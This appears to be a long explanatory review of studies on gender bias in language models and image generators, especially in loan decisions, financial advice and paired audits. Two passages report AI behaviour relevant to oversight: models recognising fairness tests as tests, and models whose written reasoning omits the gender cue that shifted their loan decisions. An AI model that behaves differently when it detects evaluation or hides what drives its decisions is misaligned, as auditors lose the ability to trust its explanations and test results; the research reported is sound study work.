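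A language model that assesses loans seems more likely to exaggerate gender patterns than a credit-risk model that isn't given gender. A first name in a loan file is an easily recognised cue to gender, while repayment is hard to predict. The gender-blind model has weaker cues. In the Taiwanese credit-card data, for example, the other columns revealed gender only faintly. This comparison extrapolates from two-class image tasks to different kinds of models and data.

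*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) derives some similar behaviour mathematically for simplified linear models, including the possibility of a best penalty and a best time to stop training. But it defines "amplification" differently, by comparing the gap in prediction error between two groups under one shared model with the gap under separate models for each group. A shared credit-risk model could amplify bias in this sense by predicting less accurately for women, even if it didn't refuse them more often.

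### The captions behind an image generator

Measuring amplification requires choosing which training examples to compare with the output. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) shows how much the result depends on this choice. The researchers prompted Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, with phrases such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" for 62 occupations. The generated images were on average 12.57 points further from an even gender split than training images whose captions named the same occupation.

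But people write captions differently from how researchers write prompts. About 60% of the captions included the person's gender, and people seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. For mechanics, captions included gender words for 68% of the images of women, compared with 30% of the images of men.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 mechanics in the training images are women. At those rates, the captions leave out gender for about 6 of the women and 56 of the men, so women make up only 10% of the people described simply as a mechanic. A model that learned exactly how people use "mechanic" on its own would draw women 10% of the time, and it would appear to have halved their share.

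Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison progressively fairer:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
| --- | --- |
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure somewhat understates the model's amplification, because many of the captions specified which gender to draw. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Even so, most of the apparent amplification came from the mismatch between prompts and captions.

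That changes the remedy, but not the result for someone who types "mechanic" and gets nine men out of ten. If the model is faithfully reproducing how people write captions, developers should consider rewriting the captions, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest.

### Newer generators

Recent studies of image generators often don't settle whether these findings still hold, because they compare the output with workforce statistics rather than the training data. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found that the generators almost always exaggerated the male majority in male-dominated American occupations. In female-dominated occupations, Stable Diffusion models more often understated the female majority. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), 48% of American scientists are women, but four versions of Stable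 Diffusion drew scientists as women only 1–18% of the time. This gap could come from the training images, the captions or the model.

Wang and Russakovsky had already shown that measured amplification can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. They had an older language model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. For the same answers, amplification was 13.7 points relative to an even split, 3.7 points relative to Wikipedia (part of the model's training text), and −12.5 points relative to American workforce figures. The proper baseline for a current language model is its own training text, which few developers publish; OLMo's is an exception.

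*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the model fixed and varies only guidance, a setting that makes an image follow its prompt more closely. Guidance is mathematically similar to a low temperature, because the probability that the image fits the prompt is raised to a chosen power. In FLUX.2, a recent image generator, higher guidance increased the majority gender's share in 96% of the tests on male-dominated occupations, and the average increase in those cases was 18 points. For female-dominated occupations, the majority's share increased in only 40% of tests. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's output without a prompt, which leans towards women. They explain that guidance pushes images away from that output, and so towards men.

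Diffusion language models, which fill in a page of blanks over several rounds, have a similar problem. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied one called LLaDA. In each round, LLaDA draws a word for every blank, keeps the words with the highest probabilities and discards the rest. If "she" is less likely than "he", LLaDA is more likely to discard it and draw again. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more likely word by about 2.3, which would reduce a 40% chance of "she" to about 22%.

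LLaDA's default method can reverse a preference. For a story about a manager, the model gave a 66% probability that the manager was a woman, but only 21% of its stories had a female manager. Exaggeration can't explain this, because it would have produced more women. Che and colleagues traced the reversal to the order in which the model fills in words. It starts with the words it is most confident about, and these make a male manager more likely before any pronoun appears. Filling in more words per round strengthened this effect.

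Ordinary language models, which write one word after another, don't have this problem. When Che and colleagues made one such model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always choose the most likely word, women's share of the main characters rose only from 78.6% to 81.7%. The average may hide larger changes in opposite directions, because some occupations lean towards men and others towards women.

Other recent tests of temperature give mixed results. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that when the text gave no gender cue, the pronoun choices of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B followed cultural stereotypes less closely at higher temperatures. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of the places that language models associate with women and men, found that temperature had little effect on most models.

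These results are compatible, because temperature hardly affects an answer that is already near certain. If a model gives one answer a probability of 99%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 only lowers it to about 95.5%. *B-score* (2025) describes such a case unrelated to gender, in which GPT-4o still favoured the digit 7 at a temperature of 1.5.

Models don't always follow the majority in their training data. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined systems that translate speech into languages with grammatical gender. None of them kept closely to the gender that was more frequent for each term in training.

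### Decisions taken from the top answer

In lending, someone has to act on the model's output, and often only the top answer counts. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six "decision models", which are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer so that software can act on the most likely one. One was Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe AI, and the other five were open.

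In one test, Havinga asked Cloudflare's clef-flash who had written a child's phrase that contained no clue to gender. The options were "girl", "boy" and "non-binary". When only "girl" and "boy" are counted, "girl" had an average probability of 59% but made up 89% of the model's top answers. This is very close to the manager example, but the share was below 100% because the probability of "girl" varied with the phrase and the wording of the question, and sometimes fell below half. A later model trained on those answers would start from 89%. But the exaggeration depended on forcing a choice. When Havinga added "can't tell" as an option, clef-flash chose it every time.

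Havinga compared a model's answers with the model's own probabilities, so the result doesn't show whether the 59% already exaggerated the pattern in the training data.

Another test, closer to credit, used 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, a transplant or a visa, and varied the person's gender, race and age. In five of the six models, the odds of a favourable answer were about 5% to 11% higher for a woman than for an otherwise identical man. Swapping gender changed between 34 and 110 of 3,150 top answers, or 1–3.5%, mostly in women's favour. Some of Jev's changes may be noise, because 1.4% of its answers changed when Havinga repeated the same request.

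Here, most of the preference doesn't show in the model's top answer. Suppose a woman's odds of a "yes" are 10.5% higher than a man's. If his probability is 80%, hers is about 82%, and both get a yes. If his is 48%, hers is 50.5%, and only she does. The answers differ only when his probability is between about 47.5% and 50%. A lender that compared approvals might therefore find almost no bias overall, even though gender decided the outcome for applicants right at the cut-off.

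TypeSafe AI suggests acting only on answers above a confidence threshold, which for a yes-or-no question means a probability of at least 75%. In the decision test, this would have removed nearly all the disagreements, since only one changed pair had both answers above the threshold.

The threshold worked less well on questions that ask which of two people fits a stereotyped description but give no evidence, so that the right answer is "unknown". IBM's granite-switch named one of the two people in 347 cases and picked the stereotyped one 76% of the time. The threshold removed 135 of those answers, but 85% of the remaining 212 were stereotyped. The stereotyped share also rose in two other models and fell in one, from 72% to 67%. A bank that automated the confident answers and sent the rest to its staff would automate fewer unsupported answers, but it couldn't assume that those were less biased.

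## From training text to gender stereotypes in output

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, so it picks up which words tend to follow which. Suppose "he" follows "The banker said that" in 700 training sentences and "she" follows it in 300. After each sentence, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that came next slightly more probable. Over many adjustments, the model's probability for "he" moves towards 70%.

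A model can also link words that never occur together, through the neighbours they share. Word embeddings, an older technique, show how this works. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, that reflects which other words tend to appear near it. Here are the counts for three words in an invented corpus:

| | Times near "home" | Times near "salary" |
| --- | --- | --- |
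| she | 60 | 40 |
| he | 40 | 60 |
| banker | 20 | 80 |

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To calculate it, multiply the matching entries, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both vectors. For "banker" and "he" this gives

(20 × 40 + 80 × 60) ÷ (82.5 × 72.1) ≈ 0.94

For "banker" and "she" it gives 0.74. "Banker" is therefore closer to "he", and would be even if no sentence in the corpus mentioned a banker alongside either pronoun. Real embeddings typically have hundreds of numbers per word, which software learns from the text.

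The best-known example is in the title of a paper by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* If you take the vector for "computer programmer", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", the result is near "homemaker". In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced a test that compares sets of words. They found that men's names lay closer to career words and women's names closer to family words, much as in psychologists' tests of people's implicit associations.

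An embedding of this kind gives each word one fixed vector. A current language model computes a word's representation from the passage around it, so the representation of "banker" in a paragraph about Maria differs from that of "banker" on its own. The general association should therefore matter most when the passage gives no other clue.

### Tracing 220 occupations from the corpus to the output

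Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, traced such patterns from training text to output in OLMo 7B, a small open model trained on a public corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents that mention it and counted how often female terms, such as "she", and male terms, such as "he" or "father", appeared in the same sentence as the occupation.

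Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male terms. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. For most occupations, women's share in the corpus was also below their share of the workforce in US labour statistics. So the text under-represents women even before a model learns from it. Wikipedia also under-represents women, who are the subject of fewer than 18% of its biographical entries, according to research that Thaler and colleagues cite.

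They then generated more than three million texts about the same occupations with three versions of the model. The first was the base model. The second, SFT, was trained further on example answers to instructions. The third, Instruct, was also trained on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The table shows women's share of the output minus their share of the corpus, in percentage points.

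| | Base | SFT | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Business and finance | −6.2 | +16.5 | +46.2 |
| Management | −5.8 | +17.8 | +44.0 |
| Cleaning and homemaking | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

The base model widened women's under-representation. Women's share fell in 21 of the 22 sectors, including personal care, which leaned female in the corpus. This looks more like a general tilt towards men than amplification in the sense of a stronger link between each job and its usual gender. A stronger link would have made the female-leaning jobs more female.

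The Instruct version went well past an even split. In business and finance, Thaler and colleagues' figures imply that women's share rose from roughly a quarter in the corpus to about 70% in the output. The researchers also measured each occupation's distance from 50–50, which averaged 25 points in the corpus, 35 in the base model's output, 21 for SFT and 25 for Instruct. The Instruct version was therefore as lopsided as the corpus, but mostly in the opposite direction. The corpus's ranking of occupations by women's share also partly remained, with construction still only about a quarter female.

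Thaler and colleagues suggest the post-training data explain the rise. The SFT examples were more balanced than the corpus, with 61% male and 39% female terms, and the preferred answers in the last stage were more balanced than the rejected ones. But both still had more male than female terms, so a model that only imitated them wouldn't produce a female majority. The model may have overshot as training pushed it away from the rejected answers.

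The prompts may also account for some of the difference. The base model completed fragments such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", whereas the other two models answered requests to describe a specific person in the job. Thaler and colleagues had to prompt the base model differently because it doesn't follow instructions reliably, but they therefore can't separate the effect of post-training from that of the wording.

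They also discarded every output that contained both male and female terms, but didn't filter the corpus this way. This alone can make a model look more biased. Suppose a model writes texts about two people, each with an independent 30% chance of being a woman. Both are women in 9% of the texts and both are men in 49%. The other 42% are mixed and get discarded, so only 16% of the remaining texts are about women (9 ÷ 58). The true effect is probably smaller, because most real texts about a single worker use the same pronoun throughout, but it could account for some of the base model's 8.5 points.

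Counting gendered words near a job title is a rough guide to who holds the job. "The surgeon thanked his wife" adds a female term to the count for surgeons, even though the surgeon is a man. OLMo 7B is also far smaller and older than the models that banks would use now.

### Younger women and older men

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines age, one aspect of how models describe women that counting women does not measure. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, so a consistent difference in online media would be a distortion.

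Researchers found that women appeared younger than men, on average, across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Some collections could be matched to celebrities' true ages, and on IMDb the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. That difference partly reflects whom the film industry employs, but human coders also judged women to be younger in Google's images for ordinary searches such as "doctor" and "banker". The age gap was larger for occupations with higher status and pay.

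Language models contained the same pattern. Guilbeault and colleagues used word associations in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, to place 3,495 social categories, from "intern" to "chairman of the board", on two scales, one from female to male and the other from young to old. Positions on the two scales were strongly correlated (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so the roles that the model associated more with men also tended to be the ones it associated with older people. Eight other language models gave similar results.

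The last part of the study is closer to how a business might use a model. In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. Résumés written without a name fell in between.

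GPT-4o mini then scored the résumés out of 100. It generally gave older applicants higher scores, and each extra year of age added 0.04 points more for a man than for a woman, or about 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men. The résumés differed in more than the name, so this wasn't a paired audit either, and some of the gap in scores may come from what the model had written in them.

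Guilbeault and colleagues call the result algorithmic amplification, but they compared GPT-4o mini's output with the census rather than with the model's training text, so the model may only have reproduced an age gap already in that text.

### How current the evidence is

In June 2026, UN Women warned that AI was spreading stereotypes about women. Its *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* gives two figures without naming the studies behind them. When language models complete sentences that begin with a person's gender, about 20% of the results are sexist or misogynistic, and 44% of the 133 AI systems in one study showed gender bias.

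Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* attributes the first figure to UNESCO. The original report, UNESCO's *Challenging systematic prejudices* (2024), gives the 20% for Llama 2 alone, which Meta released in 2023. The other models it covers are GPT-2 and an early ChatGPT, according to IRCAI's *New Report Highlights Urgent Need for Addressing Gender Bias in AI Systems* (2024), an announcement by the research centre that produced the report with UNESCO. Open Magazine's *AI Isn't Neutral* (2026) connected UN Women's warning to "tools like ChatGPT and Gemini", but the 20% figure is weak evidence of how either tool behaves today.

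The second figure, which UN News (2026) presented as evidence of a widespread problem, is even weaker. It seems to come from a tracker of biased AI systems compiled by the Center for Equity, Gender & Leadership at the University of California, Berkeley. If so, the 44% describes the kinds of bias in systems chosen because they were biased, and can't show how common bias is among AI systems in general.

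There is better evidence for UN Women's broader point that models link women with home and men with careers. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) collected 148,082 short children's stories from five models, including GPT-4o and three versions of DeepSeek-R1, and counted gendered words such as names and pronouns. When the prompt asked only for a simple story, 69–73% of these words were male in four of the models, compared with 47% in the smallest model.

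When Masoudian and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a story that featured one particular trait or type of ending, the share of male characters fell from about 72% to 64% on average. Traits that psychologists classify as stereotypically feminine, such as empathy, generally led to more female characters than stereotypically masculine traits did, such as assertiveness. The larger models' output matched this classification more closely.

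These stories lean towards men, while the Instruct version of OLMo leaned towards women when it described workers, as did Qwen2.5's stories in the previous section. The direction of bias therefore varies in what post-trained models write, and a test on one task is a poor guide to bias on another.

### Financial advice for women and for men

Results are more consistent for financial advice. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a "Wo"*, asked 33 widely used models from five companies how an investor should divide their money, changing only the word "man" to "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into equity funds, which hold company shares. The gap persisted across companies, model generations and levels of complexity. More information about the investor reduced the gap but didn't remove it.

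A gap of 1.8 points is small. If shares return four percentage points a year more than safer assets, a woman who followed the advice would lose about 0.07 points of return a year. A lump sum left alone for 40 years would end up about 3% smaller, though she would also take slightly less risk.

In practice, women and men don't send identical prompts. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues therefore asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and request advice on spending and investing in their own words. They sent these prompts to GPT-5.2, used a second model to turn its advice into numbers, and simulated the finances of people who followed it throughout their lives. Average simulated wealth at age 60 was $60,000, or 4.1%, lower with women's prompts than with men's. Advice on saving was nearly the same, but women's prompts led to a smaller share in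 equities.

To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Some prompts by women therefore carried a male label, and the reverse. This let them measure separately the effect of what people wrote and the effect of the label:

| Change in the recommended share of diversified equity funds | Percentage points |
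| --- | --- |
| A woman wrote the prompt, with the label held fixed | −0.96 |
| The label was "woman", with the prompt held fixed | −0.54 |
| Both | −1.50 |

These effects are on advice in a single period, so they are not a direct breakdown of the 4.1% wealth gap. The label alone accounts for about a third of the combined effect, and its contribution is clearly statistically significant. It had no measurable effect on advice about riskier holdings such as cryptocurrency, and its effect on advice about saving was not statistically significant. Race labels left the recommendations essentially unchanged.

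The rest of the effect comes from the questions people asked. Women wrote more often about debt and safe deposits, and men about stocks. The Stanford Graduate School of Business's summary of the research lists "family", "grocery", "credit" and "loan" among the words women used more, and "portfolio", "equity" and "crypto" among those men used more. More cautious advice may be sensible for someone who asks about grocery bills. But wording can also act as a proxy for gender, and GPT-5.2 may have responded partly to phrases that sounded like a woman's, even when the question was labeled as a man's. The experiment would then understate how much of the gap comes from the model.

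The label effect appears only in averages over many requests, so one person comparing answers with a friend would not notice it. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same prompt five times, the standard deviation of the recommended equity share was typically 6.5 points, about 12 times the effect of the label.

A model may also fill in financial details that the prompt leaves out. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) had GPT-4o advise invented Indian clients who differed in gender, age, education, caste and other characteristics. The prompts gave no bank balance or salary, and GPT-4o had to estimate each client's wealth, income and savings before and after the advice. In the simplest version of the test, it estimated men's average wealth at about 221,000 rupees and women's at about 148,000. Its estimates of monthly income differed much less, at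 roughly 13,400 rupees for men and 12,200 for women.

Men in India tend to own more than women, so these guesses may partly reflect reality. In its advice, GPT-4o also more often steered women towards cautious saving, community support and basic financial education, and men towards investing and starting a business.

Mahajan's headline percentages need checking because they don't match the averages printed in the paper. According to the abstract, men had 60% more total resources than women before the advice, but the averages imply about 48%. Mahajan also reports that naming the client's district cuts the gap after the advice to 7.9%, but the averages for those clients imply that it is still about 47%. The direction of the gap seems reliable, but its size and the effect of location do not. The texts written for women and men had low similarity (0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1), but this doesn't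 prove much by itself, because two answers to the same man would also differ in wording.

The evidence for marketing is thinner. In *Towards Equitable AI*, Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025) had ChatGPT write 1,700 slogans for a savings product, 100 for each of 17 target groups. One slogan for women read "Savings made beautiful. Empowering women, one dollar at a time!", and one for men read "Savings made easy, man-style!" Yilmaz and Ashqar sorted the vocabulary into themes such as empowerment and financial terms, and found that slogans for women differed from the general slogans more than slogans for several other groups did.

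But the prompt asked for a slogan "targeting a female individual", so a slogan that ignored gender would arguably have failed the task. A fairer test for a bank would ask for advertising to a named customer without mentioning gender, and check whether the product and interest rate offered change along with the tone.

### From a stereotyped sentence to a loan decision

Suppose a model learns from accounts of 1,000 business borrowers, 700 men and 300 women, and 10% of each group default. If the model fits these data perfectly, it will write about a man 70% of the time when asked for a story about a business borrower, and it will estimate a 10% risk of default for both women and men. The borrower's gender in the story depends on the share of borrowers who are women, whereas the risk estimate for women depends on the share of women who default. A model could therefore write only about men and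 still estimate the same risk for both groups.

A stereotype about money may help women in one task and hurt them in another. If a model associates women with caution, it may recommend fewer shares to a female investor. The same association could make a female borrower seem more likely to repay, while an association between women and inexperience would presumably work against her. The sentences alone don't show which association would affect a loan decision more, or whether either would.

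Research on older models supports this caution. Thaler and colleagues cite studies which found that the kind of internal associations measured by embedding tests may not correlate strongly with a model's behaviour on practical tasks. One is *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021). These studies don't directly test whether stereotyped writing predicts biased decisions. Post-training complicates matters further, because it can suppress an association in a model's words without removing it from inside the model.

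A loan file also normally states the applicant's income and years in her job, which leaves a model less room to assume that women earn less or have less experience. This fits Foltyn and Olsson's finding that more detail about the investor shrank the gap. Stereotypes are therefore likely to matter more when a file is thin, as it may be for a woman whose mortgage and cards are in her husband's name. A model asked to summarise such a file might even make up a shorter career than she has had, much as GPT-4o mini gave shorter careers to the invented women in Guilbeault and colleagues' résumés.

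A paired audit of loan applications directly tests whether a model's decisions differ by gender. GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design*, an explainer from the University of Edinburgh, distinguishes such audits from tests that use pairs of stereotyped sentences. But comparing decisions can miss bias that affects who applies. If a chatbot steers a woman towards saving when it would have advised a man to start a business, she may never apply for a business loan, and there will be no decision to compare.

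## Experiments in which language models judge loan applicants

The paired audit comes from experiments on people. Economists have long sent employers invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and the experiments on loan officers in Egypt and Chile worked in much the same way. Language models are easier to test, because an auditor can submit both versions of a file as often as the budget allows. For each file,

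effect of gender = average answer for "woman" − average answer for "man"

Nothing else differs between the two versions, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the gender signal. The auditor doesn't need to know who would have repaid, which avoids the problem of selective labels. But without repayment outcomes, a paired audit can't show whether either answer is right. A gender-blind model passes automatically, even if it overestimates women's risk, as the model in the short-file example did.

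Many language models answer the same prompt differently each time, and this random variation can be mistaken for bias. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFairBench* that they made this mistake in their first draft. They had shown models the same profiles under six kinds of name (white, Black and Hispanic, each male and female) and measured the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups. It was about 2.4 times the gap between two repeated runs, which looked like substantial bias. Chance alone would produce nearly all of that ratio, because the range of six random draws is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two. After correcting the method and testing four models, they found consistent differences between groups in hiring but not in lending.

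Each file must also appear equally often under each group. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) includes a side test on hiring in which applicants with Black names scored 0.42 points lower than those with white names on a five-point scale. The test's schedule had accidentally given the Black names weaker applications. The gap disappeared when each group had the same mix of applications.

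### Half a point on a $10,000 loan

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides the most detailed result on gender and credit. The prompt told the model to act as a credit evaluator at a bank and rate an application for a 36-month unsecured loan of $10,000 on a scale from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely approve). In every version, the applicant had held a full-time job for three years, earned $50,000 a year, paid $500 a month on existing debts, had $5,000 in savings and a credit score of 680, and had made no late payments in five years.

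Chupilkin described each person in one sentence, varying gender, race, age, citizenship and education. With two options for each, this gave 32 profiles. Eighteen models from 12 developers rated every profile ten times, producing 5,760 credit ratings.

| Change in the description | Effect on the rating (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman instead of man | +0.53 | 0.26 to 0.81 |
| Black instead of White | +0.94 | 0.31 to 1.58 |
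| Undergraduate degree or higher instead of less | +1.54 | 0.66 to 2.42 |
| Old instead of young | −0.41 | −0.71 to −0.10 |
| Non-Western citizenship instead of Western | −0.61 | −1.27 to 0.06 |

The average rating was 77.3, so women averaged about 77.6 and men about 77.0. Sixteen of the 18 models rated women higher, and in ten of them the difference was statistically significant. Chupilkin didn't adjust for the number of tests, but if no model had a preference, only about one of the 18 would show a significant difference in either direction by chance. The pooled effect stayed positive whichever model Chupilkin left out.

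White men without degrees received the lowest average rating, 75.9, and Black women with degrees received the highest, 2.94 points more. The separate effects of gender, race and education add up to 3.01 points, close to that difference, so there is little sign that combining them has an additional effect. Gender has the smallest effect of the three.

The interval for women accounts for differences between models, but all the ratings concern one loan and one set of finances. They don't show how the models would treat a woman with a credit score of 580 and a recent missed payment. Women also scored 0.37 points higher in a hiring task and 0.72 points higher in a rental task, which makes the result less likely to be specific to this loan file. Chupilkin doesn't identify the cause but mentions training on human feedback as one possibility.

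The effect of a half-point gap depends on how the lender uses the rating. With a cut-off of 60, this applicant would almost certainly be approved whether described as a woman or a man. But the ratings are whole numbers, so the gap could mean that a model always gives the man 77, and gives the woman 78 about half the time and 77 otherwise. With a cut-off of 78, the woman would then be approved about half the time and the man never would.

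A real lender sees many different files, and only those near the cut-off are affected:

change in approval rate ≈ gap in ratings × share of applicants at each point near the cut-off

If 4% of applicants score at each point near the cut-off, the 0.53-point gap in ratings raises women's approval rate by about 2.1 percentage points (0.53 × 4%). If the lender instead used the rating to set the interest rate, every woman would benefit, but only slightly. At a discount of 0.1 percentage points of interest per rating point, each would save about $5 a year on a $10,000 loan.

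### Approvals that flip without a stated reason

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, also found a gap of about two points when they asked models to approve or reject loans. They used 2,500 synthetic applications, many written as short letters from the applicant, and let the models reason in writing before deciding. They wanted to find biases that affect the decision but don't appear in that reasoning.

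The method is largely automatic. One language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests features that might affect decisions, such as gender, religion or tone. Another rewrites each application in two versions, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite. The model under test then decides on both versions. A feature counts as an unstated bias if it shifts decisions significantly and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

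| Model | Women's approval rate minus men's (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.8 |
| QwQ-32B | +2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | filtered out because its reasoning cited gender too often |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no significant effect found |

Only the pairs with different decisions provide evidence of a gender effect. Suppose that in 2,500 pairs, only the woman gets the loan 100 times and only the man gets it 50 times. The gap in approval rates is 2 percentage points ((100 − 50) ÷ 2,500). If gender made no difference, these 150 pairs should split about evenly, and a split this lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The 50 pairs in which only the man gets the loan show that many of the differences would still be noise.

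The published 95% intervals appear to give weaker evidence than these tests. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 0.1 to 5.5 points, but those for GPT-4.1 (−0.9 to 4.2) and Grok 4.1 Fast (−0.4 to 4.6) include zero. The likely reason is that Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with a method meant for two separate groups of applicants, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals wider than necessary.

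Arcuschin and colleagues say their effect sizes should be read as lower bounds because their strict statistical corrections suppress borderline findings. That seems wrong for the effects they do report, since results that pass a strict test tend to be those that chance has exaggerated. Stopping a test early once the evidence looks strong, as they did for several of these models, also tends to favor exaggerated results.

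An example from their university admissions task shows what the unstated bias looks like. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected Christopher Taylor, calling his test score "a significant hurdle". It admitted Christina Taylor, who had the same score, and suggested that the score might not fully reflect her potential. Neither excerpt mentions gender. Someone who read only one of them would probably find it reasonable, so a bank couldn't find this bias by reading the model's explanations one at a time. (A single pair could also differ by chance.)

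The researchers warn that the rewritten applications may differ in more than gender; for example, female names may appear alongside stereotypically female occupations. They used another language model to check for such problems, and it removed 42% of the candidate features, but some flawed pairs may have passed. In their results, Gemma 3 12B approved applications written in a formal tone 3.3 points more often than casual ones. If the rewriting made the women's applications slightly more formal, part of the 2.1-point gap in approvals favoring women could be due to tone rather than gender.

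They doubt that this explains everything, since the direction was the same across thousands of applications and models from several developers. Chupilkin's results support their view, because most models still favoured women when the two prompts differed by a single word.

### Choosing between two people

Larger gaps appear when a model has to pick one of two people. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado (2026) gave 20 models pairs of documents, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. In 12 scenarios, the chosen person gained something, such as a mortgage, a promotion or a university place. Each pair appeared twice, with the genders swapped, so a model that judged only the documents would choose women exactly half the time.

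The models chose women 56.4% of the time, so the share of pairs in which the woman was chosen both times was about 13 percentage points higher than the share in which the man was. The difference between women and men was statistically significant in every scenario, including mortgages, except the two medical ones.

That doesn't have to mean a stronger preference than in Chupilkin's experiment, because a tiny preference is enough to decide between two applications that are almost equally good. Suppose the model's ratings of the documents vary with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Adding 0.53 points to the woman's rating would then make the model choose her about 56.4% of the time. Rozado's documents may well have been this similar, because language models wrote all of them. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the same addition would make the model choose her only 51.5% of the time.

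The models' preference for women nearly vanished when being chosen was bad for the person, as with a layoff or an eviction. In those cases, the models picked women 48.7% of the time. A general tendency to choose the woman's document can't explain both the preference and its near disappearance.

The order of the two documents mattered slightly more than gender, since models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time in the favourable scenarios. Vohra and Ravikiran also found an advantage for the first of four applicants. This advantage was larger than any demographic difference in their rankings, although it is unclear from the data which effect is really bigger. Lenders usually avoid this problem because they judge applications one at a time. A lender that ranked applicants for a limited fund would need to shuffle them and average the results over several orders.

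### Names, labels and blank fields

Rozado's documents included both a first name and a field for gender. Without the field, women's share fell from 56.4% to 54.1%, so the name alone had an effect, but a weaker one.

Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the applicants' names and found no reliable gender difference in lending. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 12 credit files under 40 names. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, approved or rejected it, and ranked it against three others. Across lending, hiring and medical triage, none of the 36 planned comparisons by race or gender was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

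This conflicts with Chupilkin's result less than it seems to. In lending, the smallest difference that could be reliably detected in the ratings was about 0.04 points on the five-point scale, or about one point on a scale of 0 to 100. An effect of half a point on the 0-to-100 scale could easily have gone unnoticed. The models may also have reacted less to a name than they would have to the word "woman".

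Models can recognise some of these tests. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same file under four names and later asked what the request was for. In 89% of cases, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias. They had also ranked the four applicants equal every time, but they did the same when the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may simply reflect the otherwise identical files. When given single applications, the models never identified the request as a bias test without being asked. Chupilkin's prompt, which lists race, gender, age and citizenship in one sentence, is probably easier to recognise as a test than an ordinary loan form with a name on it.

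The same model can give very different results depending on whether a prompt states a trait or signals it indirectly. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) shows this for race in a simulated trial. Llama 3.1 convicted Black defendants 1.4 percentage points less often than white ones when only dialect indicated the defendant's race, and the gap was 14.4 points when the prompt stated it. Two other models showed the same pattern, but the direction reversed in a fourth, a legal model called Saul-7B.

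Most audits also leave out people who are not listed as male or female. *Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues, July 2026) included them in an experiment on car insurance. Six models were given 1,388 accident photographs, with details of the vehicle and the policy, and decided how much to pay. The gender field was "Male", "Female", "Non-binary" or "Not Specified", and the claimants were named James, Mary, Alex and Taylor respectively. The researchers ran every claim with and without the name, and with and without a written account of the accident.

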